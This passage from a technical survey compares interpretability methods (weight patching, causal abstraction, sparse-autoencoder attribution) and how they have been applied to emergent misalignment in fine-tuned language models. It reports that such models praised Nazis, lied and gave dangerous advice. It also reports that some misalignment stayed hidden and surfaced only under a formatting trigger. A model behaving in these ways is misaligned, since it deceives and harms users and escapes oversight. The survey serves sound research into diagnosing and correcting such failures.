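| Component 1's weights | 1 × 3 = 3 |
| Component 2's weights | 0 × 3 = 0 |

Fine-tuning never changed component 2's weights, so copying them restores nothing. Copying component 2's activation restores the whole effect because that activation includes component 1's contribution.

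If an output of 3 is harmful, an engineer can repair the model by undoing the change to component 1 or by setting component 2's multiplier to 0. The second repair also blocks every other signal that passes through component 2.

*Weight Patching* measures the effect of moving one component's weights with the score

$$E_w(c) = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{F(M_{\text{base}}^{\,c \leftarrow \text{tuned}}, x) - F(M_{\text{base}}, x)}{F(M_{\text{tuned}}, x) - F(M_{\text{base}}, x)}\right]$$

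Here $M_{\text{base}}$ and $M_{\text{tuned}}$ are the two models, $x$ is a prompt, $F$ measures the behavior, $M_{\text{base}}^{\,c \leftarrow \text{tuned}}$ is the base model with the tuned weights for component $c$, and $\mathbb{E}_x$ is an average over prompts. A score of 1 means this component's weights close the whole gap between the models, and 0 means they close none of it. The matching score for activation patching is computed by replacing the component's activation instead of its weights, using the same prompt. In the toy case, component 2 scores 1 for activations and 0 for weights.

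The main experiment studied how models learn to follow six kinds of instruction, such as writing in capital letters or avoiding commas. It compared base and instruction-tuned versions of three Llama models, with 3, 8 and 13 billion parameters. Because no single token shows whether a model is following such an instruction, $F$ measures an internal state. For each kind of instruction, the researchers computed a direction by averaging the difference between the tuned model's activations with and without the instruction. $F$ is the similarity between this direction and the model's activation at a chosen layer. Adding the direction to the base model's activations made the model follow the instruction more often, so $F$ is connected to behavior.

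For the instruction to write in capitals, activation patching in the 3-billion-parameter model ranked attention heads in the middle layers highest, while weight patching ranked individual MLP neurons in the early layers highest. Disabling a few of the top heads sharply reduced performance, but restoring only those heads in the base model recovered little. The early neurons had large effects in both tests.

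The researchers infer three stages, in which early neurons produce a signal that represents the instruction, middle-layer heads collect it and pass it on, and later neurons turn it into words. To check the link between the first two stages, they traced backward from the 20 highest-ranked heads to the neurons that supply them. For the capitals instruction, an average of 51% of these neurons matched the ones that weight patching had found directly. Across all six instructions, the average was 35%. This overlap supports a connection between the stages but leaves much of the heads' input unexplained.

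The method may also partly explain the contrast between neurons and heads. The researchers moved only two of each attention head's four groups of weights, because some models share the other two among several heads, so they could have underestimated how much tuning changed attention. They also limited the study to six instructions because the directions for the others were too weak to use.

Computing time is a practical obstacle. Testing every neuron in the largest model took about 20 days on three GPUs. A gradient-based estimate, like attribution patching, took 28 seconds, but only 49% of its top 1,000 neurons matched those from the exact test.

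### Swapping activations between a base and a tuned model

Activations can also come from a different model instead of a different prompt. Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment Is Localized*, used this approach to study how a model learns human preferences. The experiment compared Llama-3.2-1B with its instruction-tuned version on 80 pairs of answers, in which people had preferred one answer to the other. Chaudhury replaced the activations of one layer in the base model with those of the tuned model, then measured the change in

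$$\log p(\text{preferred answer}) - \log p(\text{rejected answer})$$

The increase was largest in the middle of the network, particularly around layer 8 of 16. Moving activations from the base model into the tuned one changed little. At layer 9, keeping only the four main directions of the tuned activations preserved nearly all of the effect. Chaudhury concludes that preference tuning is localized in the middle layers.

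The experiment shows that the base model's later layers can use the tuned model's mid-layer activations to favor the preferred answers, even without preference tuning of their own. It doesn't show where tuning changed the model, because the activations at layer 8 also contain the results of every earlier layer. Like component 2 in the toy case, layer 8 could be passing on a change that tuning made in an earlier layer. Chaudhury moved no weights, so the experiment cannot rule this out.

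The weak effect of the late layers is also puzzling. Replacing the last layer's full output at every token should make the base model behave almost exactly like the tuned one. If the experiment did this, the tuned model itself must have favored the preferred answers only slightly more than the base model did, and the peak at layer 8 would come from mixing the two models. If it replaced only part of the output, the effects of different layers are harder to compare.

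Chaudhury also used a regression to find the layers where the difference between the two models best predicted the improvement. It selected only layer 8, which Chaudhury takes as confirmation. But the coefficient was negative (−0.18), so larger differences at layer 8 went with smaller improvements. The study used only one pair of models and 80 examples, so it is a reason to look at the middle layers but weak evidence that tuning acted there.

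A test that moves weights from one model to another comes closer to answering that question. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) studied how models learn to refuse harmful requests, using 100 requests that a safety-tuned model refused and its base model answered. Giving the base model all the tuned MLP weights restored 61 refusals, while giving it all the tuned attention weights restored 8. The most effective block of four MLP layers, layers 8 to 11 of 28, restored 13.

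Repairing the model at these weights involves a tradeoff. The full set of MLP weights also made the model refuse 33 of 100 harmless requests in a test of excessive caution. Layers 8 to 11 caused only 1 such refusal, but they restored far fewer of the refusals that Zong and colleagues wanted.

### What weight patching can miss

Weight patching requires a second model with the same architecture that differs in the behavior of interest. Fine-tuning often provides one, since the developer usually still has the original model. If the fault arose during the first round of training, there may be no version without it to compare with. An earlier checkpoint from the same training run could help, but only if it was already capable enough to show the correct behavior.

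Even a good pair of models usually differs in more than one respect, because fine-tuning on new facts also teaches a model the format of the training examples. In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) separated the facts from the format by training an additional model on sentences of the same form that did not contain the facts under study. They then copied weights between this model and one that had learned the facts to find which weights mattered for the facts. At the last token before the answer, these weights were in the MLPs and in the matrices that write the output of attention into the residual stream. An investigator could use a similar control for misbehavior by fine-tuning a second model on harmless examples in the same format.

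Testing one component at a time can also miss changes that work only together. Suppose fine-tuning had raised component 2's multiplier from 0 to 3, in addition to changing component 1. Copying either component's weights alone would leave the output at 0, because 1 × 0 and 0 × 3 are both 0. Copying both would give 3.

Zong and colleagues found a clear example in a second pair of models, based on Llama-3.1-8B. On one set of 30 harmful requests, they moved each of the eight blocks of MLP weights separately. Seven blocks restored no refusals and one restored a single refusal, but moving all eight together restored 17. Testing only single blocks would have suggested that the MLP weights hardly mattered.

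Adding more of the tuned weights can also make the result worse. In the first pair, moving six of the seven blocks restored 64 of 100 refusals, and adding the seventh reduced this to 61. That drop is small, but on a separate set of 30 requests, adding the seventh block reduced refusals from 24 to 19.

Nief and colleagues found that the need for joint changes can vary from case to case. They fine-tuned models on invented facts about which actors had appeared together in a film, then used the tuned weights only while the model processed selected tokens. Using them for the first actor's name and the last token before the answer recovered nearly all of the tuned model's accuracy, while using them everywhere else recovered almost none. Depending on the model and the sentence, either one of the two places was enough or both were necessary.

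As with activations, patching weights in both directions can help. In the version of the toy case where both components changed, restoring the base weights of either one in the tuned model would return the output to 0, which would show that both are necessary. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) combines this kind of restoration with weight grafts and activation swaps on pairs of base and instruction-tuned models.

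Weight patching also can't show what in training caused the change. If a new version of the ventilation detector raises false alarms on cold mornings, copying weights from the old version could identify the layer whose change produces the false alarms. It couldn't show whether the new training records contained too few cold mornings or too many mislabelled ones.

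## What does causal abstraction add, and what does it leave undecided?

Patching shows how much a component matters to an output, but not what the component computes. Causal abstraction tests a hypothesis about what it computes. A researcher writes down a simple causal model of the computation, predicts what happens when one of its variables changes, and checks whether the network behaves the same way when the corresponding change is made to it.

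In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) describe a three-step method. The researcher states a hypothesis as a causal model, searches for parts of the network that might correspond to the causal model's variables, and then tests the correspondence with interventions.

### How a network might add three numbers

Suppose a network receives three numbers from 0 to 9, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and outputs their sum. A researcher hypothesizes that it first computes $S = a + b$ and then adds $c$. This two-step calculation is the high-level model. The researcher also guesses that a location $L$ in the network holds $S$.

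The test is an interchange intervention, which runs a model on one input (the base) but gives one variable the value it has for another input (the source). For example, the base could be $(1, 2, 3)$, whose sum is 6, and the source $(4, 5, 6)$, for which $S = 9$. With this $S$ inserted, the high-level model outputs $9 + 3 = 12$ for the base. In the network, the researcher copies the activation at $L$ from the run on $(4, 5, 6)$ into the run on $(1, 2, 3)$. If the hypothesis is correct, the network will also output 12.

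Causal abstraction uses ordinary activation patching and adds an exact prediction of the output. An output of 9 would show that $L$ affects the result, but it would count against the hypothesis.

An output of 12 doesn't settle the matter, however. Each number in this source is 3 higher than in the base, so a location that held the sum of any two of the numbers would produce 12. A less regular source tells them apart:

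| What $L$ holds | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 6, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 9 | 9 |
| $a + b$ | 12 | 13 |
| $a + c$ | 12 | 15 |
| $b + c$ | 12 | 16 |
| $a + b + c$ | 15 | 19 |

This is why the prediction has to hold for every pair of inputs. The 1,000 possible inputs here make a million ordered pairs.

### The map and the accuracy score

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) gives a general definition. A map from the network to the high-level model assigns each high-level variable a group of neurons and translates that group's activations into values of the variable. The groups can't overlap, and some neurons may belong to none.

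The high-level model is an abstraction of the network if two procedures always give the same result. One is to intervene on the network and translate the state that follows. The other is to translate the intervention and carry it out on the high-level model:

$$\tau(\mathcal{L}_i) = \mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the state of the network after intervention $i$, $\tau$ translates states, $\omega$ translates interventions, and $\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}$ is the state of the high-level model after the translated intervention.

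Trained networks rarely match a simple model perfectly, so researchers usually report interchange-intervention accuracy, the share of interchanges for which the two outputs agree:

$$\text{IIA} = P\bigl[N_{L \leftarrow s}(b) = H_{S \leftarrow s}(b)\bigr]$$

$N$ and $H$ are the outputs of the network and the high-level model, $b$ is the base, and $s$ is the source that supplies the new value. If the base and the source are the same input, the interchange changes nothing, so the score only measures whether the two models agree on ordinary inputs.

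In 2021, Geiger and colleagues tested networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The sentences combined words such as "every", "some" and "not" in complicated ways. A network based on the language model BERT was right 88.5% of the time, and a simpler recurrent network was right 46.3% of the time. The high-level model was a tree of logical steps, one of which computes the relation between the object phrases of the two sentences.

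For each network, they took 1,000 examples it had labelled correctly and ran interchanges on all million pairs. They then looked for the largest set of examples in which every pair matched the prediction. BERT had a sizeable set for almost every step of the tree, while the recurrent network's sets were much smaller.

They also trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a variable from a network's activations. The probes could predict the relation between the object phrases from nearly every location tested, but the interchanges showed that the network used it at only a few locations. Integrated gradients identified mostly the same important locations as the interchanges, but its scores did not show what those locations represented.

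Choosing only examples that the trained model labels correctly makes sense for explaining a skill, but it leaves out the failures. To explain a failure, the high-level model has to predict the wrong output too.

### Locating an error with an interchange

Suppose a neural network controls a ventilation unit. It first estimates $T$, how far the room is from its temperature setpoint, and then sets the airflow deviation $A$, which should be $2T$. On cold mornings, the airflow is 6 too high. Let $d$ be the room's true temperature deviation, and let $k$ be 1 on cold mornings and 0 otherwise.

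One hypothesis is that the network misreads the temperature on cold mornings, so the high airflow is a symptom. Another is that it reads the temperature correctly and makes the error when it sets the airflow. Both predict $A = 2d + 6k$ for every ordinary input, so no amount of observation can separate them. An interchange of $T$ between a cold morning and a mild one does, as this example with $d = 1$ shows:

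| | Error in the temperature reading | Error in the airflow |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature step | $T = d + 3k$ | $T = d$ |
| Airflow step | $A = 2T$ | $A = 2T + 6k$ |
| Mild morning | 2 | 2 |
| Cold morning | 8 | 8 |
| Mild morning, with $T$ from the cold one | 8 | 2 |
| Cold morning, with $T$ from the mild one | 2 | 8 |

If the misreading hypothesis is correct, the fault moves with $T$. Otherwise it stays with the cold morning.

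Interchanges between two cold mornings, or between two mild ones, would not distinguish the two hypotheses, because both predict the same result. A wrong hypothesis can therefore have high accuracy. If 10% of the test inputs are cold mornings, only 18% of random pairs combine a cold morning with a mild one, so the wrong hypothesis is still accurate on 82% of pairs.

*Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses the results for individual pairs to divide the inputs into a region where the hypothesis works well and one where it doesn't. For the ventilation controller, this analysis would show that the failures all involve pairs that mix cold and mild mornings, which the overall score of 82% doesn't show.

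The test also depends on isolating $T$. Suppose the error is in the airflow step, but the researcher copies a whole layer that contains both $T$ and $k$ from the cold run into the mild run. This would give 8, and the misreading hypothesis would pass although it is false.

### Learning the map

Isolating a variable is difficult because networks often spread it over many neurons. For example, one neuron might hold $T + k$ and another $T - k$. Changing either neuron's value alone would change both $T$ and $k$, but raising or lowering both values by the same amount changes only $T$.

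Distributed alignment search looks for such combinations automatically. In the simplest case it learns one direction, a vector $v$ of length 1, and exchanges only the part of the activation that lies along it:

$$h' = h_b + (v^\top h_s - v^\top h_b)\,v$$

Here $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the activations for the base and the source, and $h'$ is the activation after the interchange. Training keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts $v$ to make the outputs after an interchange match the high-level model's predictions as often as possible. The researcher then measures the accuracy on new pairs.

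This removes much of the guesswork, but the search now selects $v$ for passing the test. The main objections to causal abstraction concern directions and maps that pass this test without representing anything the network uses.

### Directions that work only when patched

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates the problem with a network that copies its input $x$. It has three hidden units with activations $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is 0 times the first unit, plus 2 times the second, plus the third. The signal passes through the third unit. The first unit varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second could affect the output but is dormant because it is always 0.

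With a base of 1 and a source of 5, an interchange along the direction halfway between the first two units, $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, changes the activations from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$. The output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. The disconnected unit supplied the difference between the inputs, and the interchange used it to switch on the dormant unit, but the result is the same as it would be if $v$ carried the signal.

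Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 small on the name task, where the correct answer is the name that appears only once. They used distributed alignment search to find a direction for whether the repeated name comes first or second. They searched in the MLP of layer 8, where earlier work had found no significant contribution to the task, and in the residual stream just after it. The table shows how far each interchange reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction of more than 100% means the average preference reversed.

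| What they exchanged | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, most of the effect came from the disconnected part, and swapping the whole activation made the model slightly more confident in the correct name. In the residual stream, removing the part that the name-mover heads don't read made little difference. Makelov and colleagues consider the residual-stream direction faithful to the model's computation and the MLP direction an illusion.

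They expect such illusions to be common in MLPs. In GPT-2 small, each MLP has 3,072 hidden units but writes 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three quarters of its hidden dimensions are disconnected. They also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones.

Dormant pathways may also explain why ROME can edit a fact at layers where tracing does not find it. Makelov and colleagues approximated ROME's edits with changes along a single direction. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the edit score, which has a maximum of 1, fell below 0.001.

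Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the test for illusions also rejects correct answers. In the copying network, the third unit clearly carries the signal. But its direction, $(0, 0, 1)$, splits into a disconnected part, $(0, -0.4, 0.8)$, and a remainder, $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. An interchange along the remainder alone produces only 20% of the effect (an output of 1.8 instead of 5), so by this test the third unit would be an illusion.

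They also argue that the search in the MLP failed. The interchange changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, while their own search in the residual stream reached an accuracy of about 70%. The measure Makelov and colleagues preferred can make a weak effect look strong. For example, if the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference for it halves, but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues respond that several components often contribute to one signal, so shifting the preference by half is a lot for a single component.

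Wu and colleagues are right that a large disconnected part does not prove a direction false. The result for the whole MLP is harder to dismiss because it does not depend on how one splits the direction. If exchanging everything in a layer does not shift the output the expected way, the layer as a whole probably does not pass the signal on in a normal run. Wu and colleagues agree that this MLP carries hardly any information about name position, and object mainly to calling the other cases illusions.

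The distinction matters for finding faults, whatever one calls it, because a pathway that becomes active only during an interchange cannot have caused a failure in the original run. Interchanging the whole component is a useful check, although two real signals that cancel each other out would also fail it.

### Maps that are too flexible

Distributed alignment search normally uses rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction allows more complicated maps. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map is unrestricted, then under fairly weak assumptions any network can be mapped onto any algorithm that gives the same outputs.

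One assumption is that different inputs produce different activations. A flexible enough map can then perform the computation that the hypothesis attributes to the network, by recovering the input from the activation, calculating the high-level variable, and choosing a new activation that produces the predicted output.

Sutter and colleagues confirmed this with networks whose weights were random. Using nonlinear maps, they reached over 80% accuracy on small networks. The task was to decide whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. On the name task, they reached 100% with random-weight language models. So a perfect score is possible even when the network can't do the task.

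Restricting the map to linear functions avoids the general proof, but it assumes that networks represent variables linearly. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) cite smaller networks that represent variables nonlinearly, but they knew of no pretrained large language model that does. If a larger model did represent a variable nonlinearly, a linear search could miss it. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma because they see no principled way to decide how complex a map may be.

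Even linear maps can produce false positives. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) studied two-digit addition in Llama 3.1 8B, which solves about 99% of these problems correctly. The hypothesis was that the model has a variable for carrying the one. For example, $27 + 64 = 91$ requires a carry and $18 + 11 = 29$ does not, so if the hypothesis is right, inserting the second problem's carry value into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81.

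Rotations could not reliably produce this result. A slightly more flexible map, which also stretched and skewed two of the rotated dimensions, succeeded. But when the researchers examined those two dimensions, they found that the map had connected two perpendicular directions, one that separated problems with a carry from problems without one, and another that raised or lowered the answer by 10.

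Removing both dimensions from the model reduced its accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, which suggests that it hardly uses them for addition. The researchers note that other components might have compensated, and that the model might still represent the carry nonlinearly. Their experiment therefore undermines this map, but it doesn't show that the model has no carry variable.

They also used the same kind of map to make a deliberately absurd hypothesis work in Pythia-1B, a smaller language model. The hypothesis was that the gender of a sentence's subject controls whether the verb is singular or plural, which it does not do in English.

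The ventilation controller could have the same problem. One direction in its activations might distinguish cold mornings from mild ones, while another changes the airflow. A learned map could then combine the two directions and appear to confirm that the network represents the temperature incorrectly, even if the error is in the step that sets the airflow.

### States that no input produces

An interchange along a learned direction combines part of one activation with the rest of another, which may produce a state that the network never reaches by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, tested whether three common kinds of intervention produce such states: moving activations along the average difference between two groups of inputs, using sparse autoencoders (trained tools that split activations into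 many directions), and distributed alignment search.

The Earth Mover's Distance measures how far the points of one set would have to move to turn it into another. For all three methods, this distance was greater between altered and natural activations than between two sets of natural activations. Earlier studies had reported high accuracy for such methods, so high accuracy does not show that the network was in a normal state.

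An unnatural state does not necessarily invalidate the result, and Grant and colleagues distinguish harmless from pernicious divergence. The copying network has an example of each. With a base of 1 and a source of 5, exchanging only the third unit gives $(1, 0, 5)$, and exchanging the misleading direction gives $(3, 2, 1)$. No input produces either state, since the first and third units are normally equal. The first state is harmless because it is unusual only in the third unit, which doesn't affect the output, while the second is pernicious because it depends on a unit that is normally silent.

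Checking for unnatural states would therefore reject some valid interventions and could miss some invalid ones. Sutter and colleagues point out that the maps in *Parasite Features* may change an activation to one that the model produces for other inputs. Removing the supposed variable, as they did for the carry, gives separate evidence about whether the network depends on it.

### Causes outside the hypothesis

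Low accuracy can mean that the hypothesis is wrong, that the search missed the right location, or that the map was too simple. High accuracy is more informative if the map is restricted and the test pairs distinguish the hypothesis from its rivals. Even then, as *PLOT* (2026) notes, it supports the correspondence only for the pairs tested and does not establish an exact abstraction.

*Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) points out that the accuracy score uses only the high-level model's output. Two high-level models with different internal steps can therefore have identical scores if they make the same predictions for every interchange in the test. Researchers also normally have to specify the whole high-level model before they begin.

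Li and colleagues partly relax that requirement. On a toy logic task, they recovered a high-level model from scratch by repeatedly using the inputs where a hypothesis failed to improve it. This method works when the failures appear in the test data.

In the ventilation example, suppose the controller's network misreads the temperature in the early morning, whether or not it is cold, but every cold reading in the test data comes from early morning and every mild one from later in the day. The hypothesis that the network misreads the temperature in cold weather will then pass every interchange. Testing a cold afternoon would expose the mistake, but the researcher would have to think of trying one.

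Causes in the training data are out of reach whichever inputs the researcher chooses, because every run uses the same trained weights.

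## Have these methods found the causes of misaligned language-model behaviour?

These methods have found parts of the causal chain. Researchers have identified directions and attention heads inside language models that carry misaligned behaviour, and can often switch the behaviour on or off by changing them. They have had less success showing why those parts became active.

Most of the evidence comes from emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on examples that are bad in one narrow way also misbehaves in unrelated situations. This is a good test case because the experimenters choose the fine-tuning data, so they already know the cause and can check a method's results against it.

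### A failure with a known cause

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025 when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*). The model then misbehaved on questions unrelated to code. It praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026, *Conditional misalignment*).

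Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure answers but had the users ask for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Neither dataset caused broad misalignment in their tests.

These controls are interventions on the training data, which is why the data can be called the cause. They also suggest that insecure code is harmful mainly when nobody asked for it. But when Dubiński and colleagues later fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the legitimate requests and worded the test questions like those requests, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned, compared with almost none from models trained on secure code.

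Knowing that the data caused the misbehavior still leaves open how 6,000 coding examples changed a model's answers about history or medicine.

### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

Wang and colleagues looked for the answer in GPT-4o's activations. They first showed that the effect is not specific to code, since incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects also caused it. They then trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million directions, called latents, on activations from a middle layer. People can often interpret a latent by reading the texts that activate it most. The search had three steps:

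1. They ran the original and the fine-tuned model on the same 44 prompts and measured how much the average activation of each latent had changed.
2. They kept the 1,000 latents whose activation had risen most.
3. They steered the models with each of these latents. Adding a latent's direction to the original model's activations shows whether it can produce misbehavior, and subtracting it in a misaligned model shows whether the misbehavior stops.

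The latent with the strongest effect was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so Wang and colleagues called it the "toxic persona" latent. Several other strong latents related to sarcasm, such as satirical bad advice. Steering with different latents produced different kinds of misbehaviour, and no single latent reproduced the full pattern of any misaligned model.

"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" suggests that a model learns to imitate many kinds of characters during its original training. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give such advice, because that makes the training answers more probable. Those characters also do other bad things, so the model becomes broadly misaligned. Two observations support this account. The rise in the toxic persona latent's activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned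 ones, and reasoning models rewarded for bad advice sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning.

The size of a latent's change was a poor guide to its effect. The toxic persona latent, which had the strongest effect, ranked only tenth by increase in activation, and the nine latents with the next strongest effects ranked between 31st and 573rd. A large change can show that something happened without causing the failure, as with the high airflow in the ventilation unit.

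Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found the same in four open models. They compared each misaligned model with one fine-tuned on good advice about the same subject, so that changes due to the subject would cancel out. How much a latent's activation had risen did not correlate with how well the latent could steer the model. They selected 126 latents, mainly by reading descriptions of what activates them, and 25 of these produced misalignment. Latents drawn at random from the same group of most-changed latents almost never did.

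Comparing models can also give clues about the training data. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared models' activations on the first few words of unrelated web text before and after fine-tuning. An AI agent received the differences without knowing what the models had learned. It identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning for 30 of 33 models, six of which were emergently misaligned. An agent that could only chat with the models succeeded for 39%, even with ten times as many exchanges.

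This method comes closer than the others to working back from a model to an unknown cause, but it depends on narrow fine-tuning. General chat training left little or no trace. In models that had learned false facts, mixing in an equal amount of unrelated text was enough to make the agents fail. Emergent misalignment may therefore be an unusually easy test. Wang and colleagues also note that they already knew which misbehaviour to look for and had prompts that reliably produced it.

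### Why a successful repair does not identify the cause

Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a few hundred benign examples can restore alignment. In a model trained on insecure code, about 120 examples of secure code reduced the misalignment score to 0.1%, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%.

Retraining the model on good health advice fixed the problem, although a lack of such advice cannot have caused it, since the model's fine-tuning data had been about code. Similarly, lowering a thermostat's setpoint can correct a room's temperature even when the sensor is broken. However, the model retrained on health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Wang and colleagues think that examples from another subject mainly suppress the broad misbehavior, while examples from the original subject do more to reverse the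 training that caused it.

It can even be unclear which property of the new examples repaired the model. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model on risky financial advice and then on safe advice. Just 40 safe examples seemed to realign it, and another round of risky advice did not make it misaligned again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, retraining the realigned model on risky advice did make it misaligned again, so the repair had seemed permanent largely because of the length of the answers.

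A repair can also leave the misbehavior in place and make it harder to find. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful conversation. The model looked aligned on the usual questions. When they told it to format its answers as a Python string, a format that resembles the coding data, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without that instruction.

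That effect is small, but it was much larger when they mixed the two kinds of data from the start. With 20% insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of answers to ordinary prompts were misaligned, compared with 22.3% when the prompt included the formatting instruction. Some hidden misalignment appeared even with 5% insecure code. This may explain why Wang and colleagues saw the toxic persona latent rise at 5% bad data while their misalignment score was still zero. The latent could have reflected misbehavior that their questions did not trigger.

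Repairs that act directly on activations can also work without identifying the cause. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) examines the latents whose activation fell most after fine-tuning on bad advice. The one that fell furthest is strongly active where an assistant's reply begins. Adding it back reduced misalignment to below 1% in every misaligned model tested, without making the answers incoherent. Yet subtracting many of the best repairing latents from the original model did little to make it misaligned. These latents seem to protect against misalignment, but losing them does not seem to be enough to cause it.

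### Scoring latents by their contribution to an answer

Comparing two models requires a similar model without the fault, and first keeping only the latents that change most between them may discard the ones that matter. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, instead score each latent by how much it contributes to a particular completion, the text the model writes after a prompt. This method needs only the misaligned model.

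For a completion $C$, they ask how much less probable it would have been if latent $i$ had been at its average strength at token $t$ of the prompt:

$$\Delta L_{i,t} = L(\bar s_i) - L(s_{i,t})$$

$L(s)$ is the log-loss of the completion when the latent has strength $s$ at token $t$. Log-loss is lower for more probable text. The latent's actual strength is $s_{i,t} = a_t \cdot d_i$, where $a_t$ is the activation at token $t$ and $d_i$ is the latent's direction. Its average strength over many prompts is $\bar s_i$. A positive result means the latent made the completion more probable.

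Calculating this exactly would take a separate run for each of about 2 million latents. Dupre la Tour and Mossing therefore estimate it from slopes, as attribution patching does:

$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t \cdot d_i)\,(s_{i,t} - \bar s_i)$$

Here $g_t$ is the gradient of $L$ with respect to the activation. The method averages the scores over the tokens of the prompt, then subtracts the same scores computed for an acceptable completion of that prompt. Averaging these differences over many pairs of completions leaves the latents that favor the bad behavior in general.

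An example with two latents shows why the formula multiplies two factors:

| | Slope of the loss, $g_t \cdot d_i$ | Strength above average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent A | −0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Latent B | −2 | 0 | 0 |

Strengthening B would raise the completion's probability four times as fast as strengthening A, so B is the better choice for steering. But B was only at its average strength, so it gets no credit for this completion. Dupre la Tour and Mossing distinguish latents that could cause a completion, which slopes alone identify, from latents that did cause it, which attribution identifies by also requiring them to be active. For the same reason, they recommend scoring completions that the model produced itself.

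They tested the method on two misaligned models. One had been trained on inaccurate health information and was broadly misaligned, and they sampled 35 pairs of misaligned and aligned completions from it. The other sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it should not have (undesirable validation), and they used 148 pairs for it. For each model, they selected the 100 latents with the highest attribution scores and, for comparison, the 100 whose activation differed most between the misaligned model and a separate aligned model.

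They then steered with every latent in both sets and had GPT-5 grade the answers. In both cases, more of the latents chosen by attribution than of those in the other set could steer the misaligned model away from the bad behavior or an aligned model toward it, and their average effect was larger. Many of the top latents for broad misalignment had readable themes, with associated words such as "outrage", "fraudulent" and "immoral".

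These results show that attribution is the better way to choose latents for steering. They are weaker evidence that attribution finds what caused a completion, because steering mainly tests what a latent could do. Steering a latent with a steep slope can change the model's behaviour even if that latent was inactive when the model misbehaved.

The formula has another limit. Both completions in a pair follow the same prompt, so the activations over that prompt are identical and only the slopes differ. The scores therefore show which active latents made bad answers more likely than good ones, but they cannot explain why the model answered badly on one occasion and well on another, which depends on random sampling.

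The baseline also matters because, if the average activation comes from the misaligned model itself, a latent that fine-tuning had strengthened equally on every prompt would be at its average and score near zero. The traces that Minder and colleagues found on unrelated text suggest that narrow fine-tuning does cause such constant shifts. Comparing models before and after fine-tuning could reveal such a latent, so the two methods complement each other.

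### Is the "provocative" latent a cause, a route or an effect?

The same latent, which Dupre la Tour and Mossing call the "provocative" latent, had the highest attribution score in both cases. It was also the strongest for steering toward either behavior, increasing misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. The texts that activate it most are emotional political arguments, and steering with it makes the model's language aggressive and extreme.

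Steering an aligned model by adding this latent produces both behaviors, so the latent is not a mere by-product. Steering does not show what activated the latent during training, however. In the health model, the inaccurate training data came before any change in the latent, so the latent cannot be the root cause there. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) argues more generally that explanations should start from how models generalize from their training data, and *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that data attribution can find the examples responsible.

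The latent is more likely to be a shared route through which different kinds of training lead to different bad behaviors. To confirm this, researchers would need to hold it at its normal strength in a misaligned model and measure how much misbehavior remains. Steering away from misalignment is similar, but it can push the latent below its normal strength, which might suppress the behavior even if the latent had not caused it. Calculating $\Delta L$ exactly would be a cleaner test, and for the top 100 latents it would take only about 100 extra runs per completion.

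The latent could also raise both scores just by making the model's language more extreme, even if the two behaviors normally arise in different ways. Extreme language may sound malicious in an answer to an ordinary question and too enthusiastic in a response to a user's beliefs.

Vetter and colleagues found direct evidence that a latent that can produce misbehaviour is not necessarily responsible for it. In Gemma 3, one latent made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with 35% from fine-tuning. In Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, subtracting the latent that was best at producing misalignment did not consistently realign the fine-tuned models, so those models could evidently misbehave without it.

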